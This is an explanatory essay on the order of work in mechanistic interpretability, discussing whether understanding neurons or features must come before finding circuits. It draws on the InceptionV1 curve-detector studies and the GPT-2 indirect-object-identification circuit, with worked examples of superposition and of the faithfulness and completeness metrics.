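# Neurons or circuits first? The order of work in mechanistic interpretability

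## What are the units and circuits of a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in steps that a person can follow and check. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers study single units, such as one neuron, and circuits, which are connected groups of units that together carry out some task. Whether anyone can understand a circuit before understanding its units depends a good deal on what "understand" and "before" mean, and defining those words requires first describing the network.

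### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that take in text and predict what comes next. For example, a competent model should continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example from a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running sum to which each layer $i$ adds the output of an attention block, $\mathbf{a}^{(i)}$, and then the output of an MLP block, $\mathbf{m}^{(i)}$.

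$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)}$$

After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, turns the residual stream at the final token into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a higher logit means a higher probability. If the model predicts the correct verb, the logit of "are" is higher than the logit of "is".

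A neural network computes with weights and activations. Weights are the entries of the network's matrices. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes for a particular input, so "The parents" and "The parent" produce different activations from the same weights.

An attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how strongly to weight that token and each earlier one, uses those weights to average vectors derived from the tokens, and adds the result to the residual stream. The heads matter little for "The parents", because the noun that determines the verb form is also the last word. The same test includes "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does". Only attention can move the number of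 "athlete" to the last position, four words later, and the plural noun in between suggests the wrong verb form.

The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. In its simplest form it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i \sigma(\mathbf{k}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ comes from the residual stream and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each term of the sum is one neuron, and $\sigma(\mathbf{k}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})$ is its activation. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, call $\mathbf{k}_i$ the neuron's key, the input pattern that activates it, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ its value, the vector it adds to the residual stream when active. A neuron whose key matched plural nouns and whose value raised the logit of "are" would help to finish our sentence.

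### Features, neurons and superposition

The nonlinear function also determines which coordinates are worth studying individually. If the whole residual stream were rotated, and every matrix that connects to it were rotated to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so no single coordinate of the residual stream is special. Inside the MLP, however, a rotation would change the result, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "neuron" only for the coordinates of a privileged basis. It makes sense to ask whether a single coordinate means something only in such a basis, though the coordinate may still have no clear meaning.

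A feature is a property that the network represents, for example that the subject is plural. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is a fixed combination of neurons, and that features present together add up. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The assumption has exceptions. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, cite evidence that some language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction captures. Researchers also have no agreed definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three and tentatively favors defining features as properties that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron.

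In real networks, features often do not have their own neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They checked that it was not responding to something subtle that cats and cars share. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. According to the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models has encountered polysemantic neurons.

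The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than the layer has neurons by using overlapping directions. Five directions spread evenly around a plane stand 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also produces a false signal, called interference, of about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed superposition in very small networks that had to compress a feature vector $\mathbf{x}$ into fewer dimensions and then recover it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were often active. When each was rarely active, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. This works because rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a negative bias $\mathbf{b}$ followed by the ReLU can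 remove small amounts of interference.

As Bereska and Gavves explain, a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents just two features, along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are orthogonal, yet each feature affects both neurons. Rotating the coordinates would give each feature its own axis, which no rotation can do when features are in superposition.

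### Circuits and the tests for them

A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of units and the connections among them, that carries out a given behaviour. Its form depends on the choice of unit. In *Zoom In* the nodes are features and the edges are the weights between them. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) allow coarser nodes in *Interpretability in the Wild* and build their circuit from attention heads. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes and let the circuit vary between inputs.

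Researchers test whether a unit matters by interfering with it, for example through ablation, which removes its contribution. A crude form of ablation sets the unit's activation to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later layers may rely on the unit's usual activation as if it were a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeroing and preferred mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes what varies across those inputs while keeping what they have in common.

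Activation patching is more selective. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the model. A clean run processes "The parents" and a corrupt run processes "The parent". The third run repeats one of the two, but with a single activation overwritten by its value from the other. Write $m$ for the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The effect of a unit $a$ is then

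$$m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{corrupt}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

and a large drop means that the preference for "are" depended on that unit. Putting a corrupt value into the clean run tests whether the unit is necessary. Putting a clean value into the corrupt run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Two scores apply the same idea to a whole circuit $C$ in a model $M$. Let $m(C)$ be the average of $m$ when researchers mean-ablate everything outside the circuit, $m(\varnothing)$ the average when they ablate everything, and $M \setminus C$ the model without the circuit. In the form that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use,

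$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name. Suppose the logit difference in favor of "are" is 4 for the full model, 0.5 for the fully ablated model, 3.65 for the circuit alone and 0.85 for the model without the circuit. Faithfulness is then (3.65 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.9, and completeness is (0.85 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.1.

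Both measures are needed because a faithful circuit can leave out part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues describe a model with two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. An analyst who finds only one of them gets a perfect faithfulness score. Measuring completeness reveals the mistake, because the behaviour remains when that circuit is removed. Wang and colleagues' own criterion was stricter than the ratio above, requiring the circuit and the model to keep matching after any subset of the circuit's units is removed. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of units, so they could test only a sample.

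Both scores also depend on choices that have little to do with the circuit. The software toolkit in *CircuitKIT* (2026) evaluates each circuit in six ways because changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested the scores more directly by making controlled edits to reference circuits to produce rivals of equal size. The more faithful circuit sometimes behaved worse on held-out tests. On the task that Wang and colleagues studied, the rate of one form of this misranking was 33.9% under mean ablation and 3.9% under zero ablation.

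A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on which edges are kept. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components, instead of only the edges the search had selected, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They also extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five models and found that circuits with different edges appeared, in their tests, to do the same computation. So a faithfulness of 0.9 is evidence that a circuit suffices under one kind of ablation and on one kind of input, but not that it is the only circuit that does.

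### What it is to understand a unit

"Understanding a unit" can mean at least three things. One is identifying it, which means deciding what counts as a single unit before saying what it means. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, list the candidates: a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, a group of neurons, or a direction that cuts across neurons. The network's architecture already defines neurons and heads. Finding directions usually takes an extra tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features. In the usual method for finding a circuit by hand, as Makou and colleagues describe it, researchers choose the type of unit before they do any patching.

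Describing a unit means saying which inputs activate it and what it appears to represent. Knowing its role means knowing what it contributes to a computation, given what feeds into it and what uses its output. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for "curve detectors" in InceptionV1, four of them descriptive and three about role. The descriptive arguments are that images optimised to activate the neuron contain curves, as do the photographs that activate it most, that synthetic curves activate it at the expected angle, and that rotating a photograph makes it stop firing while the detector for the next angle starts. The arguments about role are that the incoming weights implement a way of detecting curves, that later neurons using the output respond to shapes such as circles and spirals, and that weights set by hand in the same pattern largely reproduce the original neuron.

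A good description of a component can leave open what role it plays in a circuit. Earlier work had described induction heads as attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, they raise the probability of B the next time A appears. Wang and colleagues found such heads in their circuit, where the heads' output marked the position of a repeated name.

### What it is to presuppose

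The word "presupposes" is just as imprecise. If a later step presupposes an earlier one, that may mean the later step is meaningless without it, as "the third word" is meaningless until someone settles what counts as a word. It may mean only that nobody can check the later step without the earlier one. Someone who knows no Finnish can understand the claim that a translation from Finnish is accurate, but can't test it. Or it may mean only that the later step is harder without the earlier one, as a jigsaw is harder without the picture on the box.

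A small example shows how much the choice matters. Korznikov and colleagues trained a five-layer transformer on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each layer's MLP and only eight of them active at a time. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98. They ranked neurons by their causal effect on that probability and added them to a circuit until it reproduced the prediction, which took eleven neurons. To test the circuit, they set the ablated neurons to zero and divided the resulting probability of "eat" by the original, without subtracting a baseline. The circuit alone kept 95% of the probability, and the model without the circuit kept 20%.

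Identifying the eleven neurons in this circuit requires first deciding that neurons are the units to count, but it doesn't require knowing what those neurons mean. Neither the search for the circuit nor either of its scores used descriptions of what the neurons respond to.

Whether neurons must be described before a claim about a circuit can be checked depends on the claim. Anyone can check that these eleven neurons nearly suffice for "eat" without knowing what any of them represents. But testing the claim that the model predicts a food verb because a character is hungry requires a description of the hunger neuron, because nobody can pick it out without one. Korznikov and colleagues tested this claim by clamping that neuron to minus five times its activation. "Eat", "eating" and "ate" became less likely, while "spin", "point" and "wonder" became more likely.

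If the question is only whether descriptions of neurons made the circuit easier to understand, they clearly did, because they let the researchers sort it into neurons for particular words, neurons for concepts and neurons that promote the output. The descriptions were also unusually easy to obtain. In an automated test of how well a description predicts a neuron's activity, where guessing scores 0.5, this model scored 0.866 and an ordinary transformer with the same prediction loss scored 0.605. But a neuron's role depends on the circuit, so one cannot know what the hunger neuron contributes to "eat" without knowing at least part of that circuit.

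Researchers can begin in different places. Units-first work describes the units and then traces the connections between them. Circuit-first work finds a circuit for some behaviour and then describes the units inside it. Algorithm-first work proposes an algorithm that would produce the behaviour and then looks for it in the network.

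## Why do some researchers hold that units must be understood first?

The argument for starting with units extends the comparison with compiled programs, which Olah (2022) develops in an informal essay, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. A network's parameters (its weights and biases) correspond to a program's binary code, its architecture to the processor that runs the code, and its activations to the program's memory. Reverse engineering a program requires working out what its variables are. Neurons are the counterparts of variables, so Olah concludes that finding and understanding interpretable neurons is arguably the field's central task.

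### The argument from variables

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. A network's inputs vary in so many ways that nobody can understand the network by surveying its behaviour case by case.
2. The parameters are a finite description of that behaviour, so someone who understood them wouldn't need the survey.
3. A parameter determines how one activation affects another, so nobody can understand it without understanding the activations at both ends.
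4. The activations also form a space too large to survey, and people can understand it only by dividing it into parts that make sense separately.
5. Therefore mechanistic interpretability requires a division of activations into independently understandable parts.

The premises about size are hard to deny. A layer of 100 neurons that could only be on or off would have $2^{100}$ states, about $10^{30}$, and real activations take many more than two values. Realistic inputs also vary enormously, since almost any object can enter a photograph from any side. Considering only those inputs, an idea in which Olah was once quite invested, therefore doesn't remove the problem. Researchers can avoid it by studying tiny networks, or by studying a large one only near a single input. They could also restrict themselves to a narrow set of inputs on which the features happen not to interfere with each other.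 Elhage and colleagues found this last option inadequate for claims about safety, because such claims have to hold on all inputs, including unfamiliar ones.

Programmers can learn what a program does by reading its code instead of testing every input, since a short program can determine the behaviour on more inputs than anyone could list. Researchers might be able to read a network's parameters in the same way. Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, but people have managed to understand compiled operating systems, though Olah expects networks to be at least as difficult.

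Most of the dispute is about the premise that understanding a network's parameters requires understanding its activations. The line "y = x + 5" is useless to a reader who doesn't know what x and y are. Likewise, a weight of 0.7 between two neurons means that the first excites the second, but it is hard to say more without knowing what activates the first neuron and what the second one does. Reverse engineers have no variable names to go by, and sometimes they can't even tell where in memory one variable stops and the next begins, so they have to segment the memory and find out what each segment holds. The equivalent steps for a network are identifying the units and describing them.

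Segmenting helps only if the parts are independent. Elhage and colleagues call activations decomposable when they split into features whose meaning doesn't depend on the values of other features. A hundred such features need a hundred descriptions instead of $10^{30}$. Olah thinks modularity, the division of a network into loosely connected blocks, makes understanding easier but isn't what makes it possible, though many people expect it to matter more than independence. A program written as one giant function would be hard to read, but one whose memory had no coherent variables would be, in his word, "terrifying".

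Strictly, the conclusion concerns what mechanistic interpretability needs and leaves the order of work open. Olah (2020) had been blunter two years earlier in a conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. He gave two steps for reverse engineering a network: "Correctly understand all the neurons", then understand the weights that connect them.

*Toy Models of Superposition* contains a hedged version of the same view. Elhage and colleagues wrote that people can typically understand weights only when the weights connect understandable features. In their opinion the early work on circuits in vision models succeeded only because the neurons at both ends were not polysemantic, and for the method to work in general, researchers must first solve superposition, which means finding a way to list all of a model's features. (They wanted such a list for safety reasons as well, which is a separate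 argument.)

Polysemantic neurons make the weights between them hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, and nobody can consider them separately.

### Three features in two neurons

A small example shows what a weight can hide. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features, with strengths $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, along the directions

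$$\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0), \qquad \mathbf{d}_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad \mathbf{d}_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

These directions are 120 degrees apart, and for simplicity the neurons may take negative values. The layer's activation is $\mathbf{h} = x_1\mathbf{d}_1 + x_2\mathbf{d}_2 + x_3\mathbf{d}_3$. A unit in the next layer applies weights $\mathbf{w} = (1, 0)$ to this activation.

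Looking only at these weights, an analyst would report that the unit copies the first neuron and ignores the second. That is true, but it isn't informative, because all three features affect the first neuron. The effective weight on each feature is the dot product of $\mathbf{w}$ with that feature's direction:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_1 = 1, \qquad \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_3 = -\tfrac{1}{2}$$

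So the unit computes $x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_3$. If the layer had only two features, one along each neuron's axis, the same weights (1, 0) would have given effective weights of 1 and 0. Identical weights can therefore describe different computations, which we can distinguish only by knowing the directions of the features.

Now put a ReLU on the output. With each feature either absent or present at strength 1, the results are these.

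| Features present | Activation of the two neurons | Output before ReLU | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (−1/2, √3/2) | −1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1/2, −√3/2) | −1/2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

When feature 1 is absent, the ReLU removes everything the other two features contribute, and the unit behaves like a pure detector of feature 1. Elhage and colleagues describe negative interference as harmless when only one feature is active at a time, but it causes errors when features occur together. Feature 2 halves the response to feature 1, and when all three features are present they cancel, leaving the layer in the same state as when none are present, so no later layer could distinguish the two cases.

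Reversing the sign of the readout to (−1, 0) gives effective weights of −1, 1/2 and 1/2. The ReLU now lets the interference through, so the unit responds at half strength to either feature 2 or feature 3. With a bias of −1/2, it responds only when features 2 and 3 occur together without feature 1. A researcher can't tell from the numbers alone whether training produced the two weights of 1/2 because they are useful or only as a by-product of squeezing three features into two neurons.

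The example supports the premise that a weight means little until it is clear what the weight connects. But the calculation used only the directions of the features, so the effective weights would be the same whatever the features represented, even if no one had a word for it. To judge whether the −1/2 ever matters, an analyst also needs to know how often the features occur together, which they can measure by recording activations on real data, without naming the features.

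### InceptionV1, neuron by neuron

The argument grew out of a project at OpenAI to study an image classifier one neuron at a time. In March 2020 the team began publishing a series of short articles about the classifier, InceptionV1, in the online journal Distill. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to examine individually, and the team proposed trying to understand each one and its connections.

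In the opening article, *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues made three claims that they called speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study as rigorously as features. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. The claim about circuits depends on the claim about features, because circuits are made of features. Universality is less essential, but without it, *Zoom In* says, researchers would have to focus on a handful of important models and hope those models stopped changing every year.

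InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, in which each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image. The weights from one neuron to another form a small grid, often 5 by 5, with one number for each relative position. The team began with the first five layers, which contain 1,056 neurons, and sorted them into families. Most neurons in the first layer respond to edges or to contrasts of colour. Neurons that respond to lines and tiny curves appear in the third layer, and neurons that respond to boundaries between objects appear in the fifth. Some families were just convenient groupings, and the team spent only a few minutes on many of the neurons. In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

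Even this sorting relied on connections. The team classified each neuron by the images that activated it, but also by how the previous layer built it and how the next layer used it. For example, one neuron in the fourth layer detects the absence of colour. Almost all of its large incoming weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so it computes roughly "none of these colours". This is probably easier to see in the weights than in the images that activate the neuron.

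### Do curve detectors detect curves?

The team's most careful study, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), examined ten neurons in the fifth layer. It separated four things someone might mean by saying that these neurons detect curves: that curves cause the neurons to activate, rather than something that merely accompanies curves; that the neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; that they have no meaningful second function; and that as a family they cover every orientation.

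The team examined one neuron, number 379 in its layer, in particular detail. It was active in about 11% of cases. Without seeing the neuron's activation, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand as good curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way or images with no curve. These labels matched the strength of the activation well. Drawn curves raised the neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Sharp angles excited it less, and its response grew as the team rounded the angles into arcs.

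The claim that the neurons do nothing else was harder to establish, because strong activations are rare. When the team weighted images by how much they contributed to the neuron's average output, good and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of it. The rest might have come from mistakes in labelling, or the neuron might also have responded to something else. To find out, the team looked at what each neuron in the previous layer contributed, which is its activation times its weight. For a given photograph, the team generated an image of these contributions to see what had activated the neuron. Many of the doubtful photographs contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed while labelling. The team left further evidence on this point for its article about the circuit.

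The description of these neurons already depended on their circuit. *Zoom In* makes three openly circuit-based arguments, and the contribution images also draw on the circuit, although they come from a study that was supposed to be about behaviour alone. Images and drawings were enough to show that curves excite the neurons strongly, but much of the evidence that little else does came from the weights. Olah and colleagues expected this kind of evidence to matter even more for complex neurons. Testing a dog-head detector with synthetic images requires a 3D model of a dog, while examining its weights takes no more effort than for a simpler neuron.

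Describing a neuron can also involve judgement. *Curve Detectors* discusses a neuron one layer further on that looked like a detector for upward-facing curves but, confusingly, also responded at two other angles. The photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so the paper concludes that it is better described as a detector of tilted circles.

### Reading the circuit and rebuilding it

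The curve circuit is the best evidence that weights become readable once the neurons they connect are understood. The fourth layer contains simpler curve detectors, which feed the full ones in the fifth. The grid of weights from an early detector to a full detector of the same orientation has large positive numbers along an arc, surrounded by zeros and small negative numbers. These positive weights increase the full detector's activation when the early detector finds a piece of curve running in the right direction at any point on the arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the whole arc. The weights into full detectors of other orientations follow the same pattern, rotated to match.

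Someone who didn't know what either neuron does could still see the arc in those 25 numbers, but they couldn't tell that the circuit assembles a long curve from short tangent ones. For that, they would need to know that the input neuron detects short curves. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, note that researchers often publish pictures of first-layer weights and almost never look at later ones. First-layer weights connect directly to the red, green and blue values of the image, so researchers already know what the inputs represent. For later layers, the team represented each neuron by an image optimised to activate it, and compared that image to a variable name.

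Good descriptions at both ends are sometimes not enough. The team often multiplied adjacent weight matrices together, ignoring the ReLU between them, so as to see how a neuron affects another two layers later. Voss and colleagues describe a boundary detector for which this fails. It responds when one side of an edge has finer texture than the other, whichever side that is, and it does so by combining intermediate neurons that each detect one of the two arrangements. In simplified form, let $t$ be the amount by which the left side is finer than the right. The detector then computes

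$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-t) = |t|$$

but without the ReLUs the two terms cancel, and the multiplied weights suggest that fine texture has no effect at all. Here the analyst goes wrong by skipping a variable in the middle, just as Olah's argument would predict.

The team tested their account of the curve circuit by rebuilding it. In his talk, Olah described a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors, without any training. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared these artificial neurons with those the network had learned and found that they responded similarly to drawn curves across a range of sizes and orientations. According to *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), an independent account of the work, this success indicates that the team's decomposition accurately reflects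 how the circuit is organised.

That conclusion is a little too strong. The rebuilt network shows that the algorithm is enough to produce curve detectors, but the trained network also contains many small weights whose purpose the team couldn't explain. A comparison on drawn curves wouldn't reveal what those weights do with photographs. In another test, the team removed a detector for heads and necks facing right from InceptionV1 itself, and the network misclassified animals that faced right.

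### A car among the dogs

Deeper in the network, neurons and features no longer match so neatly. One neuron in a middle layer detects cars. Its weights favour windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part, and a person can read this as easily as the arc of a curve. Olah and colleagues found that in the next layer the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than passing it to another car detector. They took this as an example of superposition, which works here as long as cars and dogs rarely appear at the same place.

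An analyst might label one of the receiving neurons "dog detector" and then find a positive weight from the car neuron. Taken at face value, the weight means that wheels and windows are evidence of a dog. The sensible conclusion is that the label is incomplete. This fits the claim by Elhage and colleagues, since the analyst couldn't make sense of the weight while misunderstanding the neuron. But the analyst found the mistake by looking at the weight, and would have had one less way to find it if they had insisted on finishing the descriptions first.

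Later work suggests that even the curve detectors may have been the wrong units. The ten neurons leave gaps at some orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders learned features that fill several of these gaps, along with others that closely match the known neurons. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes both the neurons and the learned features as fragments of a closed loop in activation space, along which the orientation of a curve varies. Its method groups directions into blocks, and one block stayed active at every orientation and reconstructed the whole loop.

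The circuit has held up fairly well. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes line detectors that combine into curve detectors, and then into more complex ones, in a quite different architecture with learned features as the units. If these results are right, the OpenAI team read a broadly correct circuit from units that were slightly wrong. A rough understanding of the neurons was enough to start studying the weights, contrary to the recipe in Olah's talk. It may not be enough where neurons are less orderly. Early vision was an especially favourable place to start, because it involves few layers and simple shapes, and its neurons are close to the pixels.

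### What survives of "first"

Olah qualifies the argument by granting that the meaning of x and y ultimately comes from how a program uses them. If so, understanding a variable requires understanding some operations, but under the premise about parameters, understanding operations requires understanding variables. Applied strictly, the two requirements together would prevent anyone from starting. Programmers get round this by guessing a variable's name, reading the lines that use it, and renaming it if the name doesn't fit. The OpenAI team did much the same with curve detectors, forming a first impression from images and using weights to confirm or correct it.

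Researchers can describe some networks without intermediate variables. In a transformer with attention layers but no MLPs, they can use linearity to describe every operation in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. Olah compares this to describing a function entirely by its arguments and return value. Such transformers are an exception to the conclusion that researchers must divide up the activations in the middle of the network. They still fit the premise about parameters, because their weights connect inputs and outputs, which are units that people already understand. Similarly, the first-layer weights of InceptionV1 connect to colours.

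He thinks reverse engineering is much harder when individual neurons make no sense, as it is for a program with a strange memory layout, but he doesn't claim it is impossible. Of the definitions of a feature he discusses, he prefers the one that treats features as the independent parts of a representation, partly because it allows for features that no human understands. Under that definition, someone could find all of a network's features and still be unable to describe some of them.

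The argument is therefore strongest when "understanding a unit" means identifying it. A statement about a connection is indefinite until researchers choose what it connects, whether neurons, directions or tokens, although the choice can be provisional, as it was for the ten curve detectors. Studying connections depends less on describing what the units represent. The effective weights in the three-feature example were the same whatever the features stood for, but checking the claim that curve detectors piece together tangents required a description of the early detectors. In other cases, descriptions mostly save labour, sometimes a great deal of it. If understanding a unit includes knowing its role in a circuit, researchers can't fully understand units before they study circuits.

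## Can a circuit be found before its units are understood?

The OpenAI team looked at curve detectors before tracing the connections between them. Researchers who study language models have more often started with the circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) describes the four-step procedure that several such projects had followed.

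1. Choose a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a metric for how well the model performs it. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version that lacks the cue the behaviour depends on.
2. Choose the units, for example attention heads and whole MLP layers, or single neurons.
3. Patch or ablate units or connections, usually working backwards from the output, and discard those that barely affect the metric.
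4. Form a hypothesis about what each remaining unit does, and test it.

Researchers then vary the prompts or the units and repeat the process until they are satisfied with the explanation. In principle, the first three steps can be done without describing any unit, although the second step involves choosing what counts as a unit.

### Twenty-six heads and two names

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. It completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues picked this task, indirect object identification, because a simple rule solves it: list the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the one left. They filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56, and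 the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences. They also made corrupted sentences by replacing the original names with three unrelated ones, so that no name appeared twice and no answer was correct.

Ordinary patching measures all of a head's effects on the output, including those that pass through later heads. The team developed path patching to isolate direct effects. It runs the model on the original sentence but replaces one head's output with its output from the corrupted sentence, while holding every other head at its original output. Any change in the logits must then come directly from that head or through the MLPs, which the method recomputes.

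Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero) made the logit difference drop sharply. From the last word of the sentence, these heads attended mainly to "Mary", so the team guessed that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they passed a name's vector from early in the network through a head's weights, as though the head attended only to that name. For these three heads, which the team called name movers, the same name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

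That left open why name movers attend to "Mary" when "John" appears twice. Where a head attends depends on how a query, computed at the current position, compares with keys computed at that position and each earlier one. The head then moves a third vector, the value, from the positions it attends to. The team patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that mattered. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so the team named them S-inhibition heads, where S is the subject of the sentence. The team then patched the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values, which led back to the heads that detect the repetition.

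| Class | Number of heads | What they do in this task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and mark its position |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went", and also mark the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Attend from the last word to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
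| Name mover | 3 | Attend from the last word to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are gone |

The team found the circuit, which contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, without having to describe any neurons. But they did use descriptions of heads during the search. They patched the name movers' queries because they had already concluded that the values simply carry names, and that the keys at "Mary", which comes early in the sentence, probably held little about the task. If they had misread the name movers, they might have looked in the wrong place. So they moved back and forth between the third and fourth steps.

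They also left the MLPs alone. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of these later MLPs together left the model unable to do the task. The MLPs therefore contribute something the circuit doesn't explain.

### Self-repair

When the team mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, the average logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. They found the table's last class in a different check, when they removed all three name movers at once to see whether they had missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, most of which had contributed little before, now wrote the correct name to the output, and one of the negative name movers switched from lowering the logit difference to raising it.

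Researchers call this self-repair. Makou and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and others that reported the same kind of compensation and named it the Hydra effect. Wang and colleagues suspected, but didn't test, that it comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that the rest learns to work without them.

Self-repair makes ablation an unreliable guide to what the model normally uses. Removing the name movers has little effect because other heads compensate. Path patching shows that the name movers matter because it keeps the other heads' outputs fixed, which prevents them from compensating. Both measurements are correct. Path patching measures how much the name movers contribute in an ordinary run, and ablation measures how well the model does without them. An analyst listing the parts that carry out a behaviour has to decide whether to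 include parts that do so only when others are removed.

Wang and colleagues included the backup and negative heads in their 26-head circuit and compared it with a simpler circuit that left them out. On the ordinary faithfulness test, the simpler circuit was closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46. It did much worse on the stricter completeness test, both when the team removed heads at random and when they removed a whole class at a time. The larger circuit passed those checks. But when the team searched for the most damaging sets by removing one head after another, they found some for which the larger circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference. The simpler circuit did about equally badly in this search. The sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not explain them.

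### Reading induction heads from the weights

In some networks, researchers can find a circuit without patching. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* did this for small transformers with attention layers but no MLPs. Its main example was the induction head, which depends on a previous token head in an earlier layer.

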